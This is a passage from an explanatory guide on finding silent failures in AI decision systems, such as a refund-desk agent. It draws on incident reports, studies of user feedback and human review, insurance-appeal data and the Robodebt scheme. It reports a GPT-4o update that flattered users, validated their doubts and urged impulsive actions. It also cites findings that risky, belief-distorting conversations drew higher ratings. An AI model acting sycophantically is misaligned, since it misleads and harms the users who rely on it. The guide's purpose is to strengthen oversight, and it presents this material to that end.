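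| What changed | Dates | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Worse answers |
| A misconfiguration made very unlikely words probable | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and broken code |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler fault | 25 August to 12 September 2025, depending on the model | A prompt that worked once and then failed |
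| The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A less intelligent agent |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the agent slightly less intelligent, which the company accepted in exchange for speed, but the tests missed the other five problems. In 2025 they weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In 2026 the bug that deleted reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the people looking for it, so finding the cause took over a week. Staff had also tested the length limit for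 weeks without seeing any harm. One test showed a 3% drop only when they removed lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of tests.

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict its engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported. This slowed the search for faults in 2025, because engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The company also had no good way to connect reports with recent changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, but nobody immediately saw the connection.

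The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Reports jumped 24 days later, as the traffic change was raising that share towards its peak of 16%. Users are therefore good at exposing a large fault, but a small one can stay hidden among ordinary complaints. The refund desk's 180 wrong refusals of exception cases are 1.8% of its requests, much closer to 0.8% than to 16%.

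After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, began running them continuously on its live systems, and promised better tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy. Seven months later, users again noticed problems first, although the causes were different. Anthropic then said that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, that it would test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, and that it would release risky changes gradually. It said that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples had enabled it to find and fix the problems. *Model output quality* (2025), its incident page from the year before, also thanks users for detailed reports. In the personal assistant that Wu runs, people found about 70% of the silent failures.

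All these cases concern the quality of answers rather than decisions under a policy, for which user feedback is probably a weaker detector. A programmer who finds Thai characters in her code knows that something is wrong, and because she uses the tool every day, she can compare this week with last. The customer with the kettle makes only one request and gets a courteous refusal that cites a real rule.

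Some of the practical difficulties do apply to a refund desk. Several changes in the same month will produce a confusing mix of complaints, and staff can untangle them only if they can trace each complaint to the versions in use at the time. A shop that restricts who may read customers' messages can use the complaint form to ask for permission to read them.

### Who stays silent

Customers who don't complain may be satisfied, or they may not know that the shop made a mistake. They may not even know that it made a decision, if the agent talked them out of asking. Others notice the mistake but give up because a €40 refund isn't worth an afternoon of messages. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) examined 2,000 complaints that users of a large Chinese AI assistant typed into the chat. More than 83% of the conversations ended as soon as the assistant replied badly to the complaint, and a log would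 show each of these as a conversation that stopped.

Wrong grants produce even less feedback. The customer who was paid twice for her lamp has good reason to keep quiet. Occasionally a third party objects, as when someone discovers a bank account that a fraudster opened in their name, but wrong refunds rarely have such a victim. To find them, a refund desk has to rely on the bank, the warehouse and its own accounts.

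This asymmetry can gradually make a system too generous. Suppose the shop edits the agent's instructions whenever it decides that a batch of complaints was justified. Nearly every edit will tell the agent to grant something it used to refuse, because no complaint asks it to refuse something it used to grant. Complaints will fall month after month while wrong grants rise, and the manager will see only the drop in complaints. The shop should therefore test every edit on cases that deserve a refusal, and audit a sample of grants even when few customers complain.

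### How few people leave ratings

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but hardly anyone presses them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. Hong and colleagues counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant.

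How often users leave ratings varies a lot with the setting. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports its research tool wrote. For a similar tool, *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) counted 2,433 ratings on 30,200 questions, about 8%, and 85% of the ratings were positive. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users of an experimental chatbot rated at least one message in 19% of conversations. People who try out such a chatbot may well be unusually willing to help its makers.

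At a rating rate of 2%, the refund desk would hear from about four of the 180 customers it wrongly refused.

The few who respond aren't typical either. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites response rates of 0.5% to 5% in live systems, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to respond on some topics as on others. One remedy is to weight each topic by its true share of conversations:

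Q = Σ π × q

π is a topic's share of all conversations, q is the share of satisfied users within that topic, and the sum runs over all topics. The weighting corrects for uneven response between topics, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often than satisfied ones within a topic. Suppose 9,000 of the refund desk's 10,000 customers are satisfied and 2% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 1,000 dissatisfied customers do. The shop receives 180 good ratings and 100 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 64% when it is 90%. If the same imbalance exists in every topic, weighting won't correct it, and the shop would have to contact a random sample of the customers who didn't respond.

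Users' follow-up behavior provides more feedback than their ratings do. Alongside the 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. Nam and colleagues used a model to judge the tone of developers' follow-up messages and found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had ratings. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of the turns checked. The refund desk could look for customers who ask again after a refusal, open a second request for the same order, or dispute the card payment.

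User reactions don't measure whether a decision was right. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Customers will also ask again when the desk was right to refuse them.

Using a model to predict which users were dissatisfied is also risky. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on predicting users' reactions, half of them good and half bad. All 26 predicted good reactions too often. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the answers users liked but only 61.5% of those they didn't.

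### When ratings looked good and the testers were uneasy

In April 2025, users' approval helped a flawed update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, get released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

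The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have supported their concern. It launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

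OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. User feedback had misled the company before the launch, but by Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, the company knew it had a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial was a poor safeguard partly because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. If training on ratings makes a model more agreeable, the model will tend to pass a trial that counts ratings. The refund agent described earlier, which learned from its five-star conversations, would easily pass such a trial.

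OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch if experts judge it unwise, even when the numbers look good. A shop can do the same with little effort. Before a new prompt goes live, two experienced clerks could read 30 of its decisions, with the authority to stop the change if something seems wrong. They should also write down what bothered them so that someone can build a test for it.

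High ratings can accompany harmful answers in other settings too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received more approval than average. The paper leaves open whether this reflects a weakness of short-term ratings or users' real wish to defer.

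### What appeals against health insurers reveal

An appeal is a better signal than a rating because somebody reviews the case again. The best public figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. Under these plans, the insurer must approve some treatments in advance. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those.

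Most of these decisions probably didn't come from language models. The totals combine the work of staff, conventional software and AI.

Successful appeals overturned about 9.3% of all refusals. Appealed cases aren't a random sample, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or badly need the treatment. The error rate among appealed refusals may therefore not hold for the other 3.6 million. If it did, another 2.9 million refusals would be wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the original decision may have followed the rules.

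An audit gives a better idea of the error rate than appeals do. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services had experts review a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, people appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those. The reversal rate was therefore about six times the audited error rate, while reversals made up about 6% of all refusals, roughly half the audited rate. The comparison is loose, because the audit covered only 15 large insurers and judged the cases by a different standard.

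The 2025 figures are less complete. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF found that six of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. This figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it may not be a drop from 80.7%. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figure for the share of refusals appealed is still 11.5%.

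The reversal rate also depends on the appeals process. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own refusal. HHS OIG has suggested that this automatic review could make insurers examine appeals more carefully. An organisation could therefore lower its reversal rate just by reviewing appeals less thoroughly.

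Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, shows why the number of successful appeals is a bad guide to where the mistakes are. The first two columns come from KFF's figures for 2022, and the last is their product.

| Type of service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
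| Certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

A manager who used the last column to decide what to investigate would start with ambulances and end with equipment, even though the few people who appealed over equipment won nearly two-thirds of the time. Either those few had unusually strong cases, or many others were wrongly refused and didn't appeal. Only an audit of unappealed refusals could show which.

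### Estimating what complaints miss

An organisation can measure how much its complaints miss by finding failures independently and checking how many had already been reported. HHS OIG did this with harm to hospital patients. Its earlier review of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 had found 299 cases of harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems had recorded such cases. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals answered questions about 266 of them, and 49% were missing from those systems. In many cases staff hadn't thought of the event as harm, or recording it wasn't standard practice. TechTarget reports that a 2012 study by the same office found 86% missing.

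Those systems rely largely on trained staff, who see far more than a customer does, so a refund desk that relies on customer complaints should expect to miss more than half of its errors.

Suppose reviewers audit 100 exception cases, chosen at random from the month's 300, and find 60 wrong refusals. They then look up those 60 customers in the complaints log and find that nine of them had complained:

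share of wrong refusals that lead to a complaint = 9 / 60 = 15%

Over the whole month, the shop upheld 27 complaints about wrongly refused exception cases. If those are 15% of the total, then:

wrong refusals = 27 / 0.15 = 180

The other 153 customers said nothing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

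The estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The audit is a random sample of all exception cases.** Suppose the shop can identify only half of them, the ones in which the customer's message gave a reason. If 20% of those customers complain after a wrong refusal and 10% of the others do, an audit of the first half gives 27 / 0.20, or 135, which is 45 too few.
- **Complaints don't affect which cases reviewers audit.** If staff add cases because the customer complained, complaints will seem to catch more than they do.
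- **Both counts use the same standard.** A shop that refunds complainers out of goodwill may uphold 40 complaints although only 27 refusals were wrong, which would raise the estimate to 267.
- **Customers have had time to complain.** If reviewers check after a week, when only five of the nine have written, the estimate rises to 324.

Both counts will also miss the kettle if the auditors and the complaints staff all apply the 30-day limit literally.

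Even if every assumption holds, nine complaints are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for nine out of 60, from Wilson's formula in the previous section, runs from 8% to 26%, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 100 to 330.

When the shop knows it had 300 exception cases, the audit alone gives a better estimate, because 60 wrong decisions in a sample of 100 imply between about 150 and 207 in total. Complaints are useful when nobody knows how many exception cases there were, and in the months between audits.

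Complaints can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the averages. For example, the prompt edit that raised wrong refusals of exception cases from 180 to 270 a month was too small to set off the alarm on daily refusals. But if 15% of wrongly refused customers still complain, upheld complaints should rise from 27 to about 40 a month. The figure would rarely exceed 37 by chance alone, so an alarm set at 38 would have about a two-in-three chance of going off in the first month. Upheld complaints are more sensitive here because nearly all of them involve a wrong refusal, whereas most of the 83 or so daily refusals are correct.

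This works only while people remain equally willing to complain. If the shop puts its complaint form behind three more screens and the share of wrong refusals that lead to complaints falls from 15% to 10%, the 270 wrong refusals will produce 27 complaints, and the month will look normal. The shop should measure the share again at each audit and whenever it changes the form or the wording of its refusals.

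### A complaints process that produces evidence

A customer can challenge a decision only if she knows that the shop made one and what it was based on. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse approval, as California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports. For the kettle, "Your request does not meet our policy" would be almost useless. A better message gives the facts that the agent relied on:

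> We refused your refund because our records show that the kettle arrived on 3 May and you wrote to us on 6 June, 34 days later. Our limit is 30 days. If you received it after 3 May, tell us the date and we will check with the courier.

The customer can now see which fact is wrong. The message will also prompt some people to lie about the date, so the shop should follow through on checking with the courier.

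Complaints should go to a person who took no part in the decision. Hong and colleagues had 26 models reply to 500 complaints. For more than half of the models, a scoring model trained on users' reactions judged fewer than 10% of the replies satisfactory. The scoring model agreed with users only about 77% of the time, so these figures are rough. A simpler reason to involve a person is that an agent that applied the 30-day limit literally once will probably do so again.

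Every complaint, whether made by official form, phone or social media, needs the request number so that staff can find the logged decision and the versions that produced it.

Whoever handles the complaint should then record why the customer objected and, if the shop changes its decision, why.

| Reason for changing the decision | Example | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A record was wrong | The courier's date has the day and month reversed | Other requests with that courier |
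| The agent used the wrong rule | September headphones refused under October's limit | Other requests decided under that version |
| The rule did not fit the case | The kettle at the neighbour's | Other late requests that give a reason |
| The customer sent new evidence | A photograph of the sealed box | Whether the agent should have asked for it |
| The shop made a goodwill payment | A regular customer threatened to leave | Nothing, but count it separately |

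Without this record, the shop would be in KFF's position with the insurers, unable to tell a wrong decision from a missing document.

To find clusters, staff should compare the number of complaints in each group with the number of refusals, because the largest group will usually have the most complaints. If an established courier accounts for 40 complaints from 1,000 refusals (4%) and a new one for 12 from 60 (20%), the new courier needs attention first. Reviewers should then open the other 48 refusals involving that courier, because the same fault probably affected the customers who didn't complain.

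Insurance appeals offer a real example of such a cluster. HHS OIG examined requests from June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Insurers refused 12% of them, people appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests. The American Hospital Association reports that naviHealth refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% for other contractors. It also reports that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed refusals. naviHealth may have received harder cases, so these figures don't prove that it was worse, but they are a good reason to audit its refusals that nobody appealed.

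The shop also needs to log wrong grants that no customer has written in about. It can learn of them from a bank's notice of a reversed payment, a returned box with the wrong item inside, or an accountant's query about a double refund. It should record each of these in the same log as complaints, with the request number and a reason, so that it can search for clusters of wrong grants too.

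## What to do when a failure is found

Suppose the prompt edit that made the refund agent stricter went live on 1 September. Three months later, on 1 December, a complaints clerk notices that in one week the agent refused refunds to five customers for lateness, although each had explained why the parcel reached them late.

### Confirm the failure and find its limits

The clerk may be mistaken, so someone should get the courier's records for the five cases and have a colleague decide the cases without seeing the agent's decisions. Before anyone changes the prompt, the shop should save the log, the prompt and the version numbers of the model and tools, because undoing the edit first may destroy the evidence of what it did.

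Rerunning the five requests and other exception cases several times under both prompts shows how much the edit matters. Here the agent wrongly refuses 90% of exception cases with the edit and 60% without it, so the edit explains only part of the problem. Restoring the August prompt would still leave 180 wrong refusals a month, caused by an older fault that has been there since the launch in June.

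The first mistake in a case often comes well before the one that people notice. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 banking tasks that a customer-service agent had failed. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a required one. In 62 of the 78, the first such mistake came at least one required step before the final failure, and the median distance was four steps. Similarly, a refund desk could refuse a refund because a lookup returned the wrong order several steps earlier.

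Auditors can trace a case backwards only if the log connects its steps. Internal audit also found a second fault at the lender whose agents applied a superseded policy. Guda and colleagues report that the lender's tools kept logs but did not record the case number in each entry, so auditors could not reliably trace a rejection to the lookups behind it. The lender then required a case number on every tool call. It had to modify every tool to do this, but auditors could afterwards reconstruct any case from its number alone.

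With a log like that, the shop can search the roughly 15,000 refusals since June for those in which the customer gave a reason for the delay. Suppose it finds 2,400, of which 675 were wrong. The shop should also review a random 300 of the other 12,600. If 16 of those are wrong, the search missed about 670 wrong refusals. Reading all 12,600 would take over three hours of work for each wrong refusal found. It is better to look for what the 16 have in common, such as a second handover in the courier's record, and search for that.

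### Narrow the system before repairing it

The shop doesn't have to finish this search before it acts. If a wrong decision could cost someone their rent, the organisation should take the decision away from the agent as soon as the first few cases look wrong, and apologise later if it was a false alarm. At the refund desk, the agent can keep deciding ordinary requests but lose the power to refuse for lateness. Two lines added to the pre-execution check are enough:

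```python
    if proposal.outcome == "refuse" and proposal.reason == "outside 30 days":
        return "refer", "late refusals suspended on 1 December"
```

One named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to make this change without calling a meeting.

Staff would then have to review about 2,000 requests a month, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. If the shop has staff for only half of that, they should start with customers who gave a reason and tell the others when to expect an answer. If they rushed through all 2,000 at five minutes each, they would probably wrongly refuse some requests too.

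### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Sending cases to people helps only if those people decide better than the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because the person has too little control over the system.

The study closest to policy-driven decisions is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which concerns food assistance (SNAP). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP but do not rule on applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models generated the suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong by choosing in advance which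 ones each caseworker would see.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 that had a wrong version | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy, and lowered it most on questions that most of them could answer unaided. The result for these easy questions is rough because there were only four. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one: the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They had been asked not to look anything up, so the test was harder than normal review, where they would have the policy manual open.

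People's overall accuracy can hide the same effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people working with and without AI assistance on a range of judgement tasks. With one kind of assistance, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. The conditions may have differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that the assistance caused the drop. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the assisted committees did worse on the questions the model got wrong, where reviewers are needed most.

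A reviewer's confidence doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had been warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

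A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in one of 11. The groups were small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, a manager can't count on a warning email about the September edit to keep reviewers alert through late December.

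Professional experience doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which law students reviewed court cases with AI help. When a defendant in a US debt case doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but only if the papers meet a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with the relevant passages quoted and highlighted in the original documents. That group was 5.3 percentage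 points more accurate and took 26% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that students working without it avoided.

The same study gives a reason not to treat unaided people as the safe option. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each of these cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment entirely. The 188 included 92 randomly chosen cases in which the creditor had requested a default judgment. Six of the 92 had such defects, and the court had rejected none of them.

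### What improves detection

The law students could check each recommendation against a highlighted passage, whereas the caseworkers had only the chatbot's answer. That probably explains part of the difference, though the studies also differed in their participants, their questions and the quality of the AI.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the point more directly, on people checking factual claims that the model was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence the model had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Assistance that made people rely more on the model helped most when the model was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it brought no overall gain. The refund desk should therefore hide the agent's proposed refusal from these reviewers at first, as it does in an audit.

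A better display is not enough by itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Noticing a mistake may not change the outcome. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, but rarely revised their own ratings. The refund desk's software should not let a reviewer mark a refusal as doubtful and leave it in force.

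Reviewers also miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students did no better, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

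The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial image-labelling app. One in five of the images they had to label was cancerous. People also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and received feedback on those. When one in five of the known images was also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

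The refund desk can copy this by adding old cases with known answers, half of them wrongly decided, to the reviewers' queue and telling reviewers afterwards how they did. It should keep these cases out of its error statistics. Reviewers will spend some time on extra false alarms, but that is usually worth it to find customers who were wrongly refused.

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. People tend to give rare events too low a probability, and known cases show by how much. If p is the group's average estimate that a decision is wrong, the corrected estimate q comes from:

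ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

α and β are the values that best fit the known cases. With α = 1 and β = 1, an estimate of 35% becomes 59%, and a case that reviewers would have passed is checked again. In the field experiment, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells. Groups of nine who gave probabilities, with both individual and group estimates corrected, missed about 9% and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Few refund desks can afford nine reviewers per case, but two or three reviewers could use the method on the most expensive cases.

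### Decide the past cases again

Repairing the agent does not compensate the customers it has already wrongly refused. If the estimates are right, the refund desk wrongly refused 540 exception cases from June to August and 810 from September to November. At €40 each, it owes 1,350 customers a total of €54,000.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, shows the harm that can follow when an organisation takes too long to act on a failure. From 2015 to 2019 the government took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and used the result to calculate welfare debts, as The Conversation describes. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Spread over 26 fortnights, the income looks like A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the months on benefits, so the calculation produces a debt that doesn't exist. RNZ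 (2025) reports that the scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people for false debts, and that a royal commission linked it to multiple suicides.

Recipients disputed the debts long before the government gave way, so the failure was detectable. Correcting it has taken far longer than causing it. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million, with A$112 million in interest. A court approved a second settlement, for A$475 million, only in June 2026. RNZ puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

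Deciding individual cases again is slow and expensive. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, administering the second settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or about 13% on top of the compensation. People could choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Only people who registered in time will be considered for payment, which excludes anyone who missed the notice.

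The refund desk should use its own log to find the customers it owes, because most people it wrongly refused never complained. Where the records show that a refund was owed, it can offer one without asking for an application. Where the records are unclear, a long investigation may cost more than €40, so a fixed offer makes sense. Some customers will have opened the kettle or given it away by now, so offering a refund for an unopened box no longer helps them. The shop could offer them part of the price without a return.

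Reviewers should apply the policy that was in force at the time of purchase, and the apology should say what went wrong. A shop needs to decide separately what to do about refunds it granted by mistake. It might reasonably ask for the money back from the customer it refunded twice for her lamp, but write off small refunds that customers accepted in good faith. It should never let the faulty system calculate who owes what.

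### Repair the cause and add a permanent test

The fix for the kettle case is to clarify the policy sentence and add the coded check for a second handover, as proposed earlier. This takes longer than telling the agent to be more careful about delivery dates, but the effect of such a reminder can fade within a single case.

Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly agents stop following a diagnosis of their previous failure. In 173 reruns, they gave the agent such a diagnosis. At the start, 99% of the runs complied with it. By the fifth tool call, 29% had broken at least one of its instructions, and by the thirteenth, about half had. On the failed banking tasks, retrying without a diagnosis fixed 22 of 83, adding a diagnosis fixed 39, and repeating the corrections during the run fixed 49. The benchmark identified the failed runs. A refund desk doesn't get that information, so it can use this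 kind of repair only on failures it has already found.

Each confirmed failure should then become a permanent test. Like the checks that Wu added, this test can catch repeats rather than new kinds of failure. It should contain the smallest version of the case that still fails, plus a few related cases like those in the exception set.

A test that has never failed is weak evidence, since it may not be running. The shop should check that the new test fails on the saved September version and passes on the repaired one. Each version needs several runs, because the mistake may not appear every time. If the faulty version makes the mistake in a fraction f of runs, the chance that it doesn't appear in any of n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a mistake that appears in 30% of runs, nine runs reduce that chance to 4%. The shop should repeat the check against the faulty version every few months, and confirm that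 the warning reaches someone who is at work that day.

### Set an alarm for the next rise

Suppose the repair brings errors on exception cases down to 10%, or 30 a month, and reviewers audit 100 randomly chosen exception cases every month. They should find about ten errors, but chance will sometimes produce 13 or seven. The shop has to decide in advance how many are enough to trigger an investigation. The chance of finding at least k errors in n cases, at an error rate of p, is easy to compute:

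```python
from math import comb

def chance_of_at_least(k, n, p):
    return sum(comb(n, i) * p**i * (1 - p)**(n - i) for i in range(k, n + 1))

print(chance_of_at_least(17, 100, 0.10))  # false alarm: 0.021
print(chance_of_at_least(17, 100, 0.20))  # rise caught: 0.808
```

If the shop acts on 17 or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months and catch a rise in the error rate to 20% in about 81% of months. Such a rise causes 30 extra wrong decisions a month, and the last column below shows the total up to and including the month of the alarm.

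| Act on | False alarms at 10% | Rise to 20% caught in a given month | Average extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 7.3% of months, or one in 14 months | 92% | 33 |
| 17 or more | 2.1% of months, or one in 4 years | 81% | 37 |
| 20 or more | 0.2% of months, or one in about 40 years | 54% | 56 |

Suppose an investigation costs €1,000 in staff time. Raising the threshold from 17 to 20 saves about €220 a year in false alarms but adds about €740 in wrong refusals each time the error rate doubles. The change is worthwhile only if the rate doubles less than about once in three years. Lowering the threshold from 17 to 15 adds about €620 a year in false alarms and saves about €180 in wrong refusals each time the rate doubles, which is poor value for kettles. A benefits office would probably choose 15 or lower, because each wrong refusal may leave a family short of food.

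None of these thresholds reliably catches a small rise. If the error rate goes from 10% to 15%, an alarm at 17 errors goes off in only one month in three. The shop could also act on two consecutive months with 14 or more errors. This happens about 1.5% of the time if the error rate is still 10%, and about 43% of the time if it has risen to 15%.

The alarm is also reliable only if reviewers keep catching the same share of errors. If errors double while tired reviewers start to miss half of them, the count stays at ten. The old cases with known answers in the reviewers' queue would show that they are missing more.

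### Duties under EU and US law

The EU's AI Act makes some of these precautions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Guda and colleagues explain that such a system must record events automatically, and that people must be able to oversee and stop it. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs for at least six months.

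An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stand-alone systems covered include those used for employment, education, access to essential services and, according to National Law Review, credit assessment. A system that handles a shop's refunds is probably not among them. Other duties already apply. For example, EU data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied those restrictions to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

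The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. The refund desk launched in June and its clerk spotted the pattern on 1 December, so a shop that deleted logs after six months would have started losing records of the first wrong refusals that week. The shop should keep its logs for at least as long as a customer can bring a claim.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This requirement is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2023 guidance on how the requirement applies to AI, but Guda and colleagues note that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the requirement itself unchanged.

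A lender that discovers a silent failure may have to correct both the decision and the letter that explained it. It can't reconstruct the reasons by asking the model afterwards because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. The lender needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of which facts and which rule were used.
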